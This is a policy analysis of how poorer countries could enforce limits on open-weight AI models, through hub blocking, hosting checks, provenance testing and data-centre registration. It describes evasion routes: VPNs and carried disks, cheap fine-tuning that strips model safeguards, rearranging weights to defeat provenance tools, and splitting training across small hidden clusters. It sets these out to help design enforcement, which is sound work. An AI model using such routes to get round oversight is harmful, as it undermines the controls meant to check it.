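In August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered a nationwide block of the social network X and set fines for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. Yachmeneva's *Brazil blocked Twitter/X* tracks the block using data from OONI, a project that collects users' tests of which sites their networks block. Signs of the block appeared on 31 August, on more than 25 of the tested networks, and X stayed blocked until 11 October. Some internet providers discarded traffic to X's IP addresses, and others interfered with lookups of its domain name.

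The block failed for many users on 18 September. X had begun to send its traffic through Cloudflare, which delivers other firms' web content from its own servers, so it now shared IP addresses with banks and other services. Abrint, the trade association for Brazilian internet providers, said providers could not block those addresses without affecting the other services, according to Silicon Republic's *X 'inadvertently' returns to Brazil after changing network providers*. Blocking Cloudflare altogether could have shut down half of the country's internet services, according to an estimate in Silicon UK's *Access To X In Brazil Temporarily Restored After Change*. X said its return was inadvertent, but an adviser to Abrint suspected it was deliberate.

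The same day, the judge, Moraes, ordered X to stop using Cloudflare and similar companies to get round the block, with a fine of 5 million reais (almost $1 million) a day, according to *X Is Accused of Circumventing Brazil's Blockade* in the newspaper The Brasilians. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, had 24 hours to tell the court what it had done to restore the block. The Brasilians also reported that Cloudflare and the providers helped Anatel work out how X was getting through.

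Brazil is a large market, so its court could threaten X with fines that mattered. A smaller country might get no help from Cloudflare and have no way to collect a fine. It would probably face the same technical problem, because model hubs deliver very large files and so have good reason to use shared delivery networks.

The Brazilian figures also give a rough idea of how many people a block stops. Users in Brazil made 939,000 posts on the day before X's return and more than 2 million by late afternoon the next day, according to *Musk's X skirts Brazil ban and returns to some users*, in the Lincoln Daily News. The block therefore seems to have stopped more than half of all posts, though nearly a million a day still got through. Losing half its posts does real harm to a social network, but a similar block would be less effective against model weights, because each person who gets through can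 copy the file for others.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. Indonesia acted on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, because people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The news site TRP tested Malaysia's block for *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk's Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026), published on 12 January, and found that internet providers had already cut off Grok's website and app, but that Grok still answered questions inside X, which remained open. Blocking downloads of model weights raises the same difficulty, because the same files are often available on several sites.

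The blocks did give both governments leverage over X. Malaysia's regulator said its restriction would stay until X had effective safeguards, according to the state news agency Bernama (2026). Officials met the company on 21 January, X confirmed that the measures were in place, and the regulator lifted the restriction two days later, Bernama reported. Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, after X committed in writing to improve the service and prevent abuse, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

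This worked because xAI runs Grok and can change it for every user at once. No developer can do that with weights it has already published. A government could still block a download site to pressure it into deleting a listed model, an approach India once used against websites.

On 17 December 2014, India's telecoms department sent all licensed internet providers a confidential order to block 32 web addresses, to curb Islamic State propaganda. The addresses included GitHub, where programmers share code, and the Internet Archive. Most were entire websites rather than particular pages, according to NDTV's *DoT Reportedly Orders Blocking of 32 Websites Including GitHub, Archive.org, SourceForge* (2014). The department also told providers to report on their compliance, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Pastebin, Dailymotion, Github blocked after DoT order*.

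The order became public on 31 December. According to sources quoted in *Government blocks 32 websites to check ISIS propaganda* (Arora, 2015), the government had by that evening unblocked the sites that had removed the material. Two days later, The Next Web (2015) counted four addresses open again, including GitHub's pages for short pieces of code, and 28 still blocked. Some users did not regain access until 7 January, according to DW's *#GOIBlocks* (2015). By then, programmers with no connection to the propaganda had gone up to three weeks without tools they used for work.

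### How long a download takes

A block has to be in place before anyone downloads the model, and downloads are quick. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 15 gigabytes. A connection of 100 megabits a second carries 12.5 megabytes a second, so the file downloads in 20 minutes.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Downloading it would take about 31 hours on a 100-megabit-per-second connection and 13 days on a 10-megabit one. A model of about 15 gigabytes would take 3 hours 20 minutes on the slower connection.

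If the authority needed a week to turn a new listing into a working block, someone with a single 100-megabit line could download five full copies of Kimi K3 in that time, or about 500 of the smaller model. If a minister took months to publish the updated list in the official gazette, the block would come too late to stop anyone who had wanted the model from the start.

The file can also enter the country on a disk. A pocket-sized one holds 1.4 terabytes, and a traveller can carry it through an airport. People can then copy the file from disk to disk, or across a university network, without using the international links where a filter would sit. One copy could supply a country, although people would still need suitable hardware to run it. People can also get around a block online, using VPNs, file sharing between users, or mirrors (copies of a hub's files on other websites).

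An internet provider might notice a very large download, since few households receive 1.4 terabytes in a day or two. But restoring a backup looks much the same, and the provider would notice only after much of the file had arrived.

### The cost to local developers

China has already blocked a model hub. Its block of Hugging Face began on 7 May 2023, according to GFWeb data that Chiu (2024) reported for the news site Rest of World. Access returned briefly but had failed again by 12 September, according to L-Squared, in *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC*. Hugging Face acknowledged the problem on 20 October, telling Matsakis (2023), in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*, that it could do little about government regulations.

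L-Squared thought the site was most likely blocked because it offered models that did not comply with China's new rules on generative AI. An engineer in Beijing spent weeks trying to get the site restored and wrote to the national cybersecurity response centre, saying that training models had become almost impossible. The departments the engineer contacted passed the matter to one another.

Some developers suffered far more than others. Companies and universities tended to have legal VPNs and could carry on, but beginners and independent programmers often had no reliable VPN. Some who did were nervous about using it after the authorities confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had used one. Chinese substitutes offered much less. ModelScope had just over 1,000 models in July 2023, when Hugging Face had more than 200,000. A search for Meta's Llama on Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing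 site, produced about 200 results, compared with over 9,000 on Hugging Face.

China's block on Hugging Face did not hold back the country's leading companies, which went on publishing their models there even though ordinary Chinese users could not open the site. By August 2026 Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO: China is winning the open-model AI race* (Stan, 2026). One Chinese commenter had wrongly predicted that the country would "inevitably be behind" in AI.

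China's experience offers poorer countries little reassurance, because China had companies able to build their own hubs and train their own models. In a country without such companies, most people working on AI are students, small firms and research groups that adapt foreign models to local languages, much like the Chinese beginners and independent programmers. A team like the one behind Uganda's Sunflower needs to compare several base models before choosing one, and then needs somewhere to publish its adapted model.

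A government could exempt universities and registered companies, as China in effect did, but the filter would then mostly block people whose operations are too small or too new to register.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without providing a supervised alternative moves demand into informal channels, where nobody can audit it. The evidence is indirect. It includes American cases of chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but neither concerns downloads from a blocked hub. The argument is still plausible, because a hub has records that an investigator could request, while there may be no records if people copy disks from one another.

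### The risk of censorship

Some of the people who want a model on their own computer are hiding from their government. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) describes how the Human Rights Foundation trains activists to use AI. Companies that run closed models can read users' questions and may have to hand them to the authorities, whereas a model running on a laptop sends nothing out. Gladstein accepts that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for much of the activists' work. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so Gladstein is too optimistic in asserting that nobody can stop people downloading from such a site. International limits on releasing open-weight models would give other governments a respectable reason to block it too.

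Governments also tend to extend blocking powers to new uses, and people can hardly appeal against an order when they don't know the reason for it. India's 2014 order against GitHub relied on Section 69A of its Information Technology Act. The Mainstream's *India orders ISPs to block Supabase under Section 69A, access remains patchy* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 the government used the same section against Supabase, a database service popular with software developers, and gave no official reason. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) describes how, in the following weeks, users of X and Meta's platforms found their posts and accounts blocked under Section 69A, also without an explanation.

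A law could limit the danger by requiring a judge's approval, a published list of blocked sites and an expiry date for each order. The danger also depends on the blocking method. DNS blocking gives a government almost no new technical ability, since any provider can already edit its own lookup server. Inspection equipment, however, stays in place after the regime's list has changed or lapsed, and officials can use it to block a newspaper as easily as a model hub. A release regime should therefore not require poor countries to install such equipment, even if richer parties offered to pay.

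### The case for blocking

The argument for blocking is that most people won't make much effort to get around it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Chiu that blocking AI sites might not keep Chinese developers from reaching them through VPNs, but did make access harder for the average person. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone versions with the safeguards already removed on a popular site still creates an obvious risk. A block would at least stop people who would have downloaded such a model only because it was easy to get.

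Legitimate firms such as banks would probably obey a law against using covered models even without a block, though a block would also deter them from building products on files from the site. Under China's draft security rules of 2023, companies offering AI services to the public were not to build on models that lacked a government filing, which excluded nearly everything on Hugging Face whether or not a company could open the site.

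That leaves casual users, for whom the effect of a block depends on the model's size. Few own hardware that could run Kimi K3, so blocking it would change little. Many more could run a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer, so blocking models of that size might prevent some misuse, at least by people unwilling to look for another copy.

Even then, blocking all of Hugging Face to keep casual users from a few dozen small models would do more harm than good in a country whose developers depend on the site. Hugging Face can remove the models itself with far less disruption to other users. A network block is easier to justify against a site that offers little except covered models and whose owners ignore requests to remove them. Local developers would lose almost nothing, and DNS blocking would be enough to deter casual visitors. But the owners could reopen the site under another name within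 days, and the authority would then have to write to all 60 providers again.

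## Policing domestic hosting and fine-tuning

Once someone has a copy of a covered model, the state can act only where the copy runs. That could be a student's laptop, a ministry server, a machine rented by the hour or a data centre full of AI chips. The authority can learn a lot about some of these and almost nothing about others, and the model's size largely determines which ones it must police.

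### How much hardware a model needs

To answer questions at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all of a model's weights in fast memory. Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so an operator would need at least 18 of them for the weights alone. Users' conversations also take up memory, and AI servers usually hold eight chips, so the operator would probably buy or rent three servers, or 24 chips. Eight newer chips with 192 gigabytes each would be just enough for the weights.

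A 15-gigabyte model with 30 billion parameters fits on a single gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others.

A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory could hold Kimi K3 and run it without AI chips, but slowly. Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors. The slower speed would be tolerable for someone who can leave a few questions running overnight, but not for a company with thousands of customers.

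| Hardware | Largest model at 4 bits, counting weights only | What the authority could see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer with one 24-gigabyte card | 48 billion parameters | Almost nothing | Prosecute if another investigation turns up a copy |
| Single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips | 1.28 trillion | Import and sales records; the files too, if a public body owns the server | Audit public bodies; search private premises with a warrant |
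| Rented cloud machine | Whatever the customer pays for | The customer's name, payments and hours of use, through the host | Require customer identification; order the host to shut the machine down |
| Cluster of 24 chips with 80 gigabytes each | 3.84 trillion | The site, its owner and its main customers | License the operator, send removal orders and inspect |

### Personal computers and private servers

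A model on a personal computer works without an internet connection, so neither the internet provider nor the authority can observe its use. Searching homes for model files would be out of proportion to almost any risk. The police would mostly find covered models by accident, for example on a laptop seized in a fraud case, and only if their examiner recognised the file.

People who publish a covered model are easier to catch. Uploading a model requires an account, and the hub may have an email address and connection records that a prosecutor can request. A few prosecutions might deter others, though a careful uploader would use a false name and a VPN.

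A server with eight AI chips is harder to hide than a laptop. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, so the supplier and the customs service probably have a record of the sale. The authority can use those records to identify the server's owner, but not to find out what the server runs. For that, officials need either the owner's cooperation or a warrant, and a court will want more justification than the purchase itself.

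The government has more power over public bodies. It can tell ministries, public universities and state-owned companies to list the models they run, and send a technician to check the lists against the files on their servers. It can also put the same requirement in supplier contracts. In a country with very few AI servers, public bodies may own a large share of them, as the university does in the hypothetical country. An audit would mostly find innocent cases, such as a research group that downloaded a model before the regime listed it, and the authority could usually settle these without prosecuting anyone.

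### Rented machines and customer identification

The easiest hosts to police are those that sell access to a particular model, because they advertise it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) counted at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offered DeepSeek's latest model. An official can find them by reading price lists, and a removal order need only give the model's name. Moonshot AI relies on this visibility too. Its licence requires companies that serve Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with Moonshot.

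Other hosts rent out bare machines. They know how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and who pays, but not what the customer runs. They also have good reason not to look, since a machine may hold a hospital's patient records. A law that made hosts scan every customer's files would drive away legitimate customers, and encryption would defeat the scan. It makes more sense for the authority to wait until it has evidence against a customer, then order the host to preserve or shut down that customer's machine.

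The authority can trace a customer only if the host knows who the customer is. Banks already have "know your customer" duties to check identity documents, find out who owns a company and keep the records. The United States has been extending these duties to computing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes an earlier proposal that would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify customers. A January 2026 rule on exporting certain advanced chips to China required the buyer to screen its own customers (Federal Register, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that this screening had to cover companies that rent the chips remotely.

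A US rule of November 2026 goes further and will directly affect some developing countries. Data centres with advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The rule also requires licences for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned users.

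The American rule on chip use already requires a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil to know who ultimately owns its large customers, and a regime limiting open-weight releases could use the same records at little extra cost. But because the rule covers only who uses the chips, it does not stop a Brazilian host from running a Chinese model for Brazilian customers. The regime would have to add a separate duty on hosts concerning the models they run.

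Customer checks also have limits. A customer can set up a shell company or rent through a reseller, and a provider can know a customer's real name without knowing which model the customer is running. Checking customers quickly is difficult even for a large company. After the June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals, Anthropic disabled two models worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

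A host could also ask customers what they plan to do. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an American regulation since withdrawn, a cloud company in some cases had to ask whether a customer intended to export a trained model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to. A release regime could have hosts ask about covered models in the same way. A customer with bad intentions would lie, but a prosecutor might find it easier to prove a false declaration than to prove what an erased machine had been running.

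If the four commercial data centres in the hypothetical country have a total of 400 customers who rent servers, and each check takes two hours, the first round would take the companies 800 hours, or about 100 working days. They could manage that, though a small host might lose customers to a foreign one that didn't check them. The law should also restrict access to the records, because the government could use them to find out who rents a server for an opposition newspaper.

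Many governments would have few hosts to license. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had a public cloud region, a group of data centres where a cloud company rents out machines. Only 30 had regions with graphics chips, according to the same count. In most developing countries, people who need to rent a large machine do so abroad, where their government cannot give orders to the host.

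### Recognising a covered model

Suppose an auditor finds a 15-gigabyte file named "assistant-final" on a ministry's server. If someone has compressed or fine-tuned the model, the file's fingerprint will not match any on the international list. The listing body could add fingerprints of common compressed versions, but anyone can make a new version with a different fingerprint.

The file's description may not identify the original model either. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research finding that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face are listed without naming the model they came from.

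Provenance tests estimate whether one model derives from another. One kind only requires sending prompts to the suspect model, so it also works on a model offered through an API. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models, then compares the first token of each answer. The test reports a match if the suspect's first tokens agree with the possible parent's significantly more often than with those of any unrelated model.

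The method found 80 to 90 per cent of derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of its matches were correct. But about three-quarters of the models in the test sets were derivatives, so there were few chances for false alarms. If an authority tested mostly models that were not derivatives, a larger share of its matches would be wrong. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

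An examiner with access to the weights can better identify which base model a suspect model was derived from. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples numbers from fixed positions in the suspect model's weights and compares them with samples from 37 well-known base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes on a laptop. It identified the correct base model for all 13 derivatives in the main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

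A sample of that size leaves room for error. If the comparisons were independent, a tool that wrongly matched 2.8 per cent of unrelated models would still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false matches in 107 comparisons. Suppose an authority scanned 1,000 models, 20 of which derived from a covered model. At that rate, the tool would wrongly match about 27 of the other 980, more than the number of real derivatives. The authority should therefore examine a match more closely before sending a removal order.

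*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods for detecting whether one model derives from another, testing them on 56 models of up to 14 billion parameters from seven families. Two of the methods, PCS and ICS, compare weights. They matched no unrelated models but missed some derivatives. Three others, REEF, CREF and AttnDiff, compare models' internal signals as they process text, and they wrongly matched most unrelated pairs. Models trained on similar data develop similar internal signals, and the usual measure exaggerates the similarity. In one setting, it gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976 out of 1.

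The TrFP method runs 200 prompts through a model and records how much each layer changes the signal, how that amount varies from layer to layer, and how far the signal has moved from its starting point. It made no errors in the comparison, but its inventors also designed the test.

| Method | Access needed | Derivatives missed | False matches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Questions only | 10–20% | 5–10% of all matches | Nikolić and colleagues |
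| modelDNA | Samples of the weights | 0 of 13 | 0 of 107 unrelated pairs | Bin Adil and Aamir |
| PCS | Weights | 8.3% | None | Tang and colleagues |
| ICS | Weights | 6.1% | None | Tang and colleagues |
| REEF | Internal signals | None | 100% of unrelated pairs | Tang and colleagues |
| CREF | Internal signals | None | 97.9% of unrelated pairs | Tang and colleagues |
| AttnDiff | Internal signals | None | 71.4% of unrelated pairs | Tang and colleagues |
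| TrFP | Internal signals | None | None | Tang and colleagues |

A small authority could use modelDNA or a similar tool, because two minutes on a laptop adds little to an examination that lasts several days. TrFP would be harder to use because the examiner has to run the suspect model. To run a 4-bit derivative of Kimi K3, the authority would need about 18 chips of its own or the cooperation of the host under investigation. TrFP also requires its 200 prompts to stay secret, and an international body would struggle to keep them secret if it sent them to well over a hundred national authorities.

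Some derivatives would still go undetected. modelDNA returns no verdict on certain 4-bit formats, and for other heavily compressed files it can identify the parent but cannot distinguish a plain compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended an existing model from 32 layers to 48. Someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can defeat three of its four kinds of evidence. It also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the two models share no weights. Most legal definitions of a derivative would probably also exclude a distilled model, even one with much of the original's ability.

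Developers could help by putting an identifying mark into the weights before release. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marks survived further training on two other datasets, and they also survived compression. But marking wouldn't help with models already public, and a developer outside the regime would have no reason to add a mark.

A disputed match between two models can also be hard to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. On one measure, the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied it, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. A start-up facing a removal order would need someone to check the evidence, and few courts in poor countries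 could do that on their own.

Even a perfect provenance test could confirm only a model's origin, such as that Sunflower derives from Qwen 3. The authority would still need a laboratory to find out whether an adapted model had kept a dangerous ability.

### Fine-tuning inside the country

People can also make derivatives locally, with very little computing. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in just under three hours, and eight sharing the work perfectly would finish in 22 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the job would cost less than $10.

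Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its reporting threshold at 10^22 FLOP, about 2,400 times the compute used in this fine-tuning run. One H100 would need 289 days to reach it. In a year, the 16 chips at the hypothetical country's university could complete about 48,000 runs of this size, each far below the threshold.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards cheaply. The host can't distinguish such a run in its records from one that teaches the model a local language, because both appear as a few hours of heavy use by a paying customer. A reporting threshold low enough to catch these runs would also require students to report their coursework. The European Union has the same problem. Gomes points out that, under its guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, but the most dangerous changes may need very little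 computing.

Gomes adds that safeguards can also fail on closed models when their owners let customers fine-tune them, so restricting weights addresses only part of the problem. That is true, but the owner of a closed model can examine a customer's training data and close the account, which nobody can do for someone who has downloaded the weights.

Customer checks aimed at large rentals would do little to catch people who fine-tune smaller models. A rule for customers with 18 or more chips would cover a service based on Kimi K3, which uses at least that many for as long as it runs, but fine-tuning a smaller model takes only a few chips for an afternoon. The authority will usually learn of the fine-tuned model only when the person who made it publishes it, sells access to it or uses it to commit another crime.

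### Whether restriction moves use out of sight

These gaps support Gomes's warning that restriction without a supervised alternative drives use into informal channels. Gomes also expects people to depend more on foreign cloud companies or move to providers outside Western rules. An alternative such as a subsidised, monitored public cloud would let auditors see more of the activity, though Gomes accepts that people determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

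The most concrete of Gomes's chip-smuggling cases is a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025. The US Justice Department had broken it up by December 2025. The case shows that some buyers will break the law to get computing power. Model weights are harder to police in one respect, because they cross borders without shipping papers. But someone who cannot get a covered model can often use a lawful one that is nearly as good, while an AI company has no good substitute for advanced chips.

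Gartner's 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders covered employees using public AI tools that their employers had prohibited, which breaks office rules rather than the law. Some of the organisations only suspected that this was happening. Public AI tools are also typically websites whose owners can record every request. The survey therefore suggests that people ignore inconvenient bans, but not that they switch to models nobody can monitor.

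Only the third piece of evidence is about weights. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where cloud companies can't monitor their use. But people adopted these programs while the models were freely available, so their popularity is not evidence that restrictions drive users to run models locally. To test that claim, researchers would need to measure local use before and after a government restricted a model. The closest case is China's block on Hugging Face, after which some developers reportedly used VPNs and others went without.

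Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes the opposing view that large models cannot easily be used in secret. It argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach both. The memory calculation supports this for Kimi K3, since few people own hardware that can run it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold more than half of the world cloud market, according to Bresnick and colleagues. A legal order to one or two dozen companies would remove most of the commercial supply of such a model, even with thousands of copies of its weights in circulation.

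The reply fails for a 30-billion-parameter model, because anyone with a good graphics card and a copy of the file can run it without the platform or the cloud. Gomes's prediction is most convincing for models of this size. A government that restricted them would lose whatever information it could have had from hubs and hosts, and gain little control.

Other governments would issue most of the orders to large hosts. The 16 companies that serve DeepSeek's model are unlikely to have offices in the hypothetical country, so its authority could act only against the five sites within its borders. Chinese cloud companies may change this as they expand. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China's AI companies give weights away to sell related services. If one of them ran the foreign-owned data centre, the authority might have to order the country's largest host to withdraw its owner's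 main product.

The division between large and small models will also shift, because smaller models keep gaining abilities that once needed a data centre. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If a 30-billion-parameter model came to match today's Kimi K3, an authority that had licensed every cluster in the country would still have no way to find it.

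## Registering and inspecting data centres

A government is much more likely to find a cluster that can serve a model as large as Kimi K3 than a file on a laptop, because the cluster has an address, an owner and an electricity bill. Most governments would have few such clusters to find. In a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, cited by Gomes, only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips, so more than 160 of the 193 United Nations members had none.

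The count is two years old and leaves out university clusters and companies' own servers. A newer estimate, from the think tank Institute for Progress, measures chips instead of countries. It puts China's potential remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The US government has given no figure. Even the low estimate would fill about ten data centres of 100 megawatts each. EconoTimes gives no breakdown by country, but sites that large can't be spread across many countries. A few developing countries probably have very large sites to inspect, while most have almost nothing.

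### Power use and training time

A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so two servers draw about 20. For larger sites, a reasonable estimate is 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The training times below assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, as before.

| H100s at the site | Electricity | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
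| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 70,000 | 100 megawatts | 6 minutes | 10 hours |

Suppose the hypothetical country uses 2,000 megawatts of electricity on average. A 100-megawatt data centre would take 5 per cent of that and need its own substation, so nobody could hide it. A site with 1,000 chips would take 0.07 per cent. The local electricity company would know the customer, but the amount of electricity used would not identify the site as a data centre, because a cold store or a textile mill can use as much. The university's 16 chips use about as much as ten large air conditioners, which is too little for an analyst to pick out of grid data.

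Grid data also omit sites that generate their own power, a common practice where supply is unreliable. A 1,000-chip site running on diesel would burn roughly 8,400 litres a day and need a tanker delivery every few days. A 16-chip site would burn about 120 litres a day, which a pickup truck could deliver.

If a regime covered only training runs of 10^24 FLOP, it could therefore find most of the relevant sites from electricity records. To cover runs of 10^22 FLOP as well, it would have to find clusters too small to show up in those records.

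Small sites can also work together. Sixty hidden clusters of 16 chips would have 960 chips in total, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if the connections were fast enough. Over ordinary internet lines it would take longer. Scher and Thiergart expect that if an agreement banned large training runs, cheats would spread the work across many sites, and that inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small data centres.

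### Choosing a threshold

The 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would cover the 24-chip cluster that an operator would probably use to serve Kimi K3, but only by coincidence. The limit is based on chip speed, while running a large model depends mainly on memory. AMD's MI300X chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and is about 1.3 times as fast as an H100. Eight of them have enough memory for Kimi K3's weights but count as only about 11 H100-equivalents, so the owner would not have to register them.

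A regime meant to limit the use of covered models should therefore set a memory threshold as well. A threshold of one terabyte of AI-chip memory per site would catch both clusters. Within a few years, as chips gain memory, it would also catch many ordinary business servers, so someone would have to keep raising it.

Suppose the foreign-owned data centre has 1,000 H100s, one of the three local ones has 40, and the other two have none. Under the 16-chip limit, the government would have to monitor two sites, plus the university if it bought a third server. Under a one-megawatt threshold, it would have to monitor only the foreign-owned site.

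### Building the register

Scher and colleagues would locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, public sources, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and state intelligence. Clerks can do much of this work. The best place to start is the chips, because secret data centres are hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart point out that only a few companies make AI chips, which makes their sales fairly easy to follow.

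A country that makes no AI chips has to import them. AI servers cost many times as much as ordinary ones, so a customs clerk who knows nothing about AI can look for them by searching import declarations for high unit values. If importers had declared 5,000 shipments of servers over five years and the search narrowed these to 100, one clerk could check them in 25 working days, at two hours each. The search would miss smuggled chips and any that an importer had undervalued.

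Older chips are harder to count because they must be converted to H100-equivalents. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, performs 312 trillion operations a second in the same 16-bit format, a little under a third of the H100's rate. A site could hold 50 A100s without exceeding 16 H100-equivalents, but not 51. The international body could publish a conversion table so that countries would not have to work this out themselves.

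The clerk would then compare the customs list with electricity accounts above a certain size, building permits for server rooms and large generators, and advertisements from companies that rent out computers. Each site on the combined list would get a form for reporting its address, owner, chip types, serial numbers, power supply and links to other sites.

Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because some owners will not respond and because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They also reject the cheaper plan of tracking only new chips. Although new chips will soon outnumber existing ones, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A poor country would therefore have to search old paperwork for existing chips. A short amnesty for late registration would probably bring in more of these chips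 than a threat of prosecution, since many owners will never have heard of the rule.

An engineer can check the completed forms against electricity bills. Forty H100s should draw about 56 kilowatts. If the local data centre declared forty but its bill showed 200 kilowatts more than its other equipment would use, the authority would have grounds for a visit.

The draft treaty relies on intelligence agencies as well as police, so American or Chinese officials might learn of an unregistered cluster before the host government does. An authority that had honestly declared every site it knew of could then have to explain one it had missed.

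### Visiting a site

Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay in the building. Governments could do this immediately, since the visits require only access and fairly ordinary skills.

The foreign-owned site's 1,000 chips would fill 125 servers. Inspectors can read serial numbers in minutes through software, but the operator controls that software. Opening a server is more reliable, but someone has to switch it off first, and a customer may be using it. Inspectors can therefore open a random sample rather than all 125. If the company had emptied ten servers and sold their 80 chips, five times the treaty's limit, opening 20 servers would give an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one.

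Keeping a person on site would cost far more. Staffing a post day and night takes about five people, given the 168 hours in a week and time off for holidays. Two sites would need ten people, twice the authority's entire staff, and would cost $300,000 a year at $30,000 per person. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, because they consider it necessary for reliable checks. A small country could afford little more than cameras and unannounced visits.

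Chips could eventually help verify their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. This check could confirm that a chip had not gone to another continent, but not that it was still in a small country. It would also reveal little about the site, which owners might welcome.

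The chip signs each answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart expect that preventing this would require better-protected chips. Scher and colleagues note that if the feature came to existing chips as a software update, an owner could decline to install it. An inspector would still have to visit those chips.

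### Finding out what the chips do

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether an operator is training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a record of how they use their chips and then show that the chip time not accounted for is too short for a forbidden training run.

Large limits are easier to check than small ones. At the working speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 6,900 chip-hours, and a run of 10^24 takes about 694,000. The local data centre's 40 chips provide 86,400 chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, too few for the larger run. The smaller run would take 8 per cent of them, so the operator would have to account for at least 92 per cent of the chip-hours to rule it out.

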